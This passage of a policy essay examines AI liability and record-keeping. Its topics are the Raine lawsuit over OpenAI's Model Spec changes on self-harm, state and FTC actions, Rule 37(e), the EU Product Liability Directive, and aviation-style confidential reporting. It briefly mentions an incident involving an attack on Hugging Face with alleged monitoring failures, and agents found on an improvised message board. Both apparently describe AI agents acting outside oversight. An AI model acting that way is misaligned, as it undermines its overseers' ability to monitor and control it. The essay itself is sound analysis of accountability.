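| Guidelines from July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | Provide "a space for users to feel heard and understood", offer crisis resources, do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule to keep users engaged |
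| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is not on the list of disallowed content; the model should "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" | OpenAI weakened the safeguard again |

The dates and wording in this account are better established than the plaintiffs' interpretation of them. The 2022 text covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not every discussion of suicide. Edelson PC concedes that the 2025 version still said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", but argues that OpenAI knew this was ineffective. Elsewhere, the complaint says the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests but barred it from asking users what they intended.

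The complaint also links the February revision to a rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits, but many other things could have caused the increase. A published rule shows only how OpenAI wanted its model to behave. To connect the rule to ChatGPT's replies, a court would need evidence of how OpenAI used the new text in training and when the retrained model reached users.

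The public versions don't show why OpenAI made the changes. The plaintiffs allege that it put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI could also have had a safety reason, such as a worry that a flat refusal would leave a distressed person with no help. The plaintiffs don't know who made the decisions either, and are suing up to ten unnamed employees whom they hope to identify later. The Spec's history gave them the old and new text and the dates, but they need OpenAI's internal records to learn who approved the changes, why, and on what evidence.

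Even so, the published text helped the family make a more serious accusation. TIME (2025) reported that, according to the family's lawyers, the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. They would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also blames his "misuse" of the product, TechSpot reports, and argues that he broke terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. Its other defences include Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI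 Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*.

OpenAI is using its activity log in its defence, and gave the court the complete chat transcripts under seal. Its decision to change the model's rules is less prominent in that defence. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the family's lawyer complained that the company's response ignored both revisions of the Model Spec.

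### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

State governments have relied more on what OpenAI told the public about safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance. It quotes advertisements and reassurances to parents at length. It cites the Model Spec to argue that a Florida court has authority over OpenAI's non-profit foundation, because the foundation publishes the rules that govern ChatGPT.

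On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence (Newsroom America, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation and a pause in testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Texas brought a similar consumer-protection case (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

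California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state proves this, a written policy will have made the case against OpenAI easier, because the court can compare the company's conduct with its own standard. A company without a policy would avoid that comparison, although the state could still argue that it had been careless.

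The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil demands of more than 50 pages each. A person familiar with the inquiry told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the demands covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify.

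Such demands can cover the decision records that METR's investigators did not see. But the inquiry also covers METR itself, according to the headline *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC may simply want what METR learned at the two companies. If outside evaluators expect to hand over their notes, though, companies may show them less.

### Has OpenAI published less since the lawsuits?

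After reading the Raine complaint, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to stop publishing old versions of its rules. A competitor that publishes nothing doesn't give plaintiffs a convenient table of changes. Plaintiffs can still demand internal versions once a lawsuit is under way, but they first need enough facts to file it.

OpenAI has not taken that course. In October 2026, a year after the amended complaint, it published a new dated version of its Model Spec and a changelog. Mowshowitz (2026) could compare the old and new texts only because both were public, and in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* he judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

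The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that some of the cuts went beyond style, including sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI also added several pages on how to use context and a new section on supporting human oversight.

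One changelog entry records that the rule on controlling and communicating side effects is now "a user-level principle", which users can override. It was previously a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override. Readers can see that a safeguard has become easier to waive, but the entry, as Mowshowitz quotes it, gives no reason for the change.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the revision because more capable models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, a reason unrelated to lawsuits. That is plausible, but general values are also harder to use in court than specific instructions. The Raines' lawyers could build an argument on an order never to quit a conversation, but they would have found that much harder if the rule had been to act with care. There is no evidence that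 this legal advantage influenced OpenAI.

In February 2025, six months before the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post about each update, though it promised to publish new versions regularly on GitHub. That earlier reduction in publicity therefore wasn't a response to their lawsuit.

The Model Spec is one document from one company, and OpenAI has its own reasons to publish it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as part of making AI something more people can understand and help shape. Other companies may have decided against publishing a changelog because of the Raine case, and outsiders would not know. A legal duty to publish would reduce this deterrent, because every company would face the same legal exposure.

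### When the evidence is missing

If lawsuits punish companies for what they write down, the law also needs a penalty for having no records. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. It applies when a party should have preserved information for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost information that can't be restored or replaced.

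The court's options then depend on the company's intent. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge may impose heavier penalties only if the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence; gross negligence isn't enough. These penalties are presuming that the evidence was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must do so, or deciding the whole case against the company.

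Suppose the chatbot company automatically deleted its activity log after 30 days. If the user's family wrote to the company on day 10 and staff forgot to stop the deletion, the family could ask the court for measures to repair the harm to their case. If a manager let the deletion go ahead because the log looked bad for the company, the court could tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable to the company. If nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit until day 40, after the log was gone, Rule 37(e) would provide no remedy.

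Rule 37(e) also doesn't cover records that never existed. A company that saves every email but makes its safety decisions by phone hasn't lost anything it should have preserved. The rule on its own could therefore encourage people to write less down. Covering unrecorded decisions requires a separate duty to create records.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is tougher on companies that withhold evidence. It covers products, including software such as AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the AI Act's logging rules, it applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it could cover the invented chatbot. People can claim for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

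A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the claimant normally still has to show that the defect caused the harm. The presumption does not require proof that the company withheld the evidence on purpose, so it is much easier to obtain than the heavier penalties under Rule 37(e).

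However, the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A company that never wrote down its reason for a threshold of 0.70, or lawfully deleted its logs after six months, could reply that it has nothing to disclose. National courts will have to decide when to accept that reply. The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Courts must also presume a defect, or the causal link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

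These presumptions give the company a reason of its own to keep good records. People can generally bring claims for ten years after a product goes on the market, and a company that wants to rebut a presumption in year eight will need to show which threshold was in force and why it was reasonable.

### Reports that people can make safely

Aviation regulators worry that fear of punishment will stop people from reporting mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the person who sent them, unless they involve an accident or a crime. The FAA will also usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA removes names before it shares the reports and cannot punish anyone, which probably makes it easier to trust.

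US law separately bars using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Families can still sue and use the underlying facts, including maintenance records, but they can't put the Board's conclusions about the cause before a jury. In the Alaska Airlines case, this law would have protected the Board's analysis but not Boeing's removal record, if one had existed.

Denmark's experience suggests that such protection can have a large effect. In 2001 it passed a law that made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but kept their reports confidential and free of penalties. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group, describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to 980 in the first year. The law changed several things at once, including what staff had to report, so the whole increase can't be attributed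 to protection. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer, although it gave investigators far more to learn from.

A similar scheme could help with a warning like the one OpenAI's staff had around 26 May 2026, when a team noticed agents on the improvised message board. An employee could report it to an outside body without fear of punishment, and other companies could check their own systems for the same problem. Without that protection, few staff would risk their jobs or their employer's defence in a lawsuit to send a report.

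This protection should not extend to the change and decision records themselves. To defend themselves, the Horizon sub-postmasters needed records of who had altered their accounts, and a rule that kept such records out of court would have helped Fujitsu and the Post Office. Also, a person who approves a threshold of 0.70 is using authority over other people's safety, not admitting a mistake.

Companies would also have an incentive to label ordinary records as protected reports. In the Google cases, the judges described employees who copied lawyers into business messages so that the company could claim legal privilege over them. A protected-reporting law for AI should therefore state that a fact in a report stays available from its original source. The family of the chatbot's user could then still obtain the record of the threshold change, even if an engineer had described the change in a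 confidential report.
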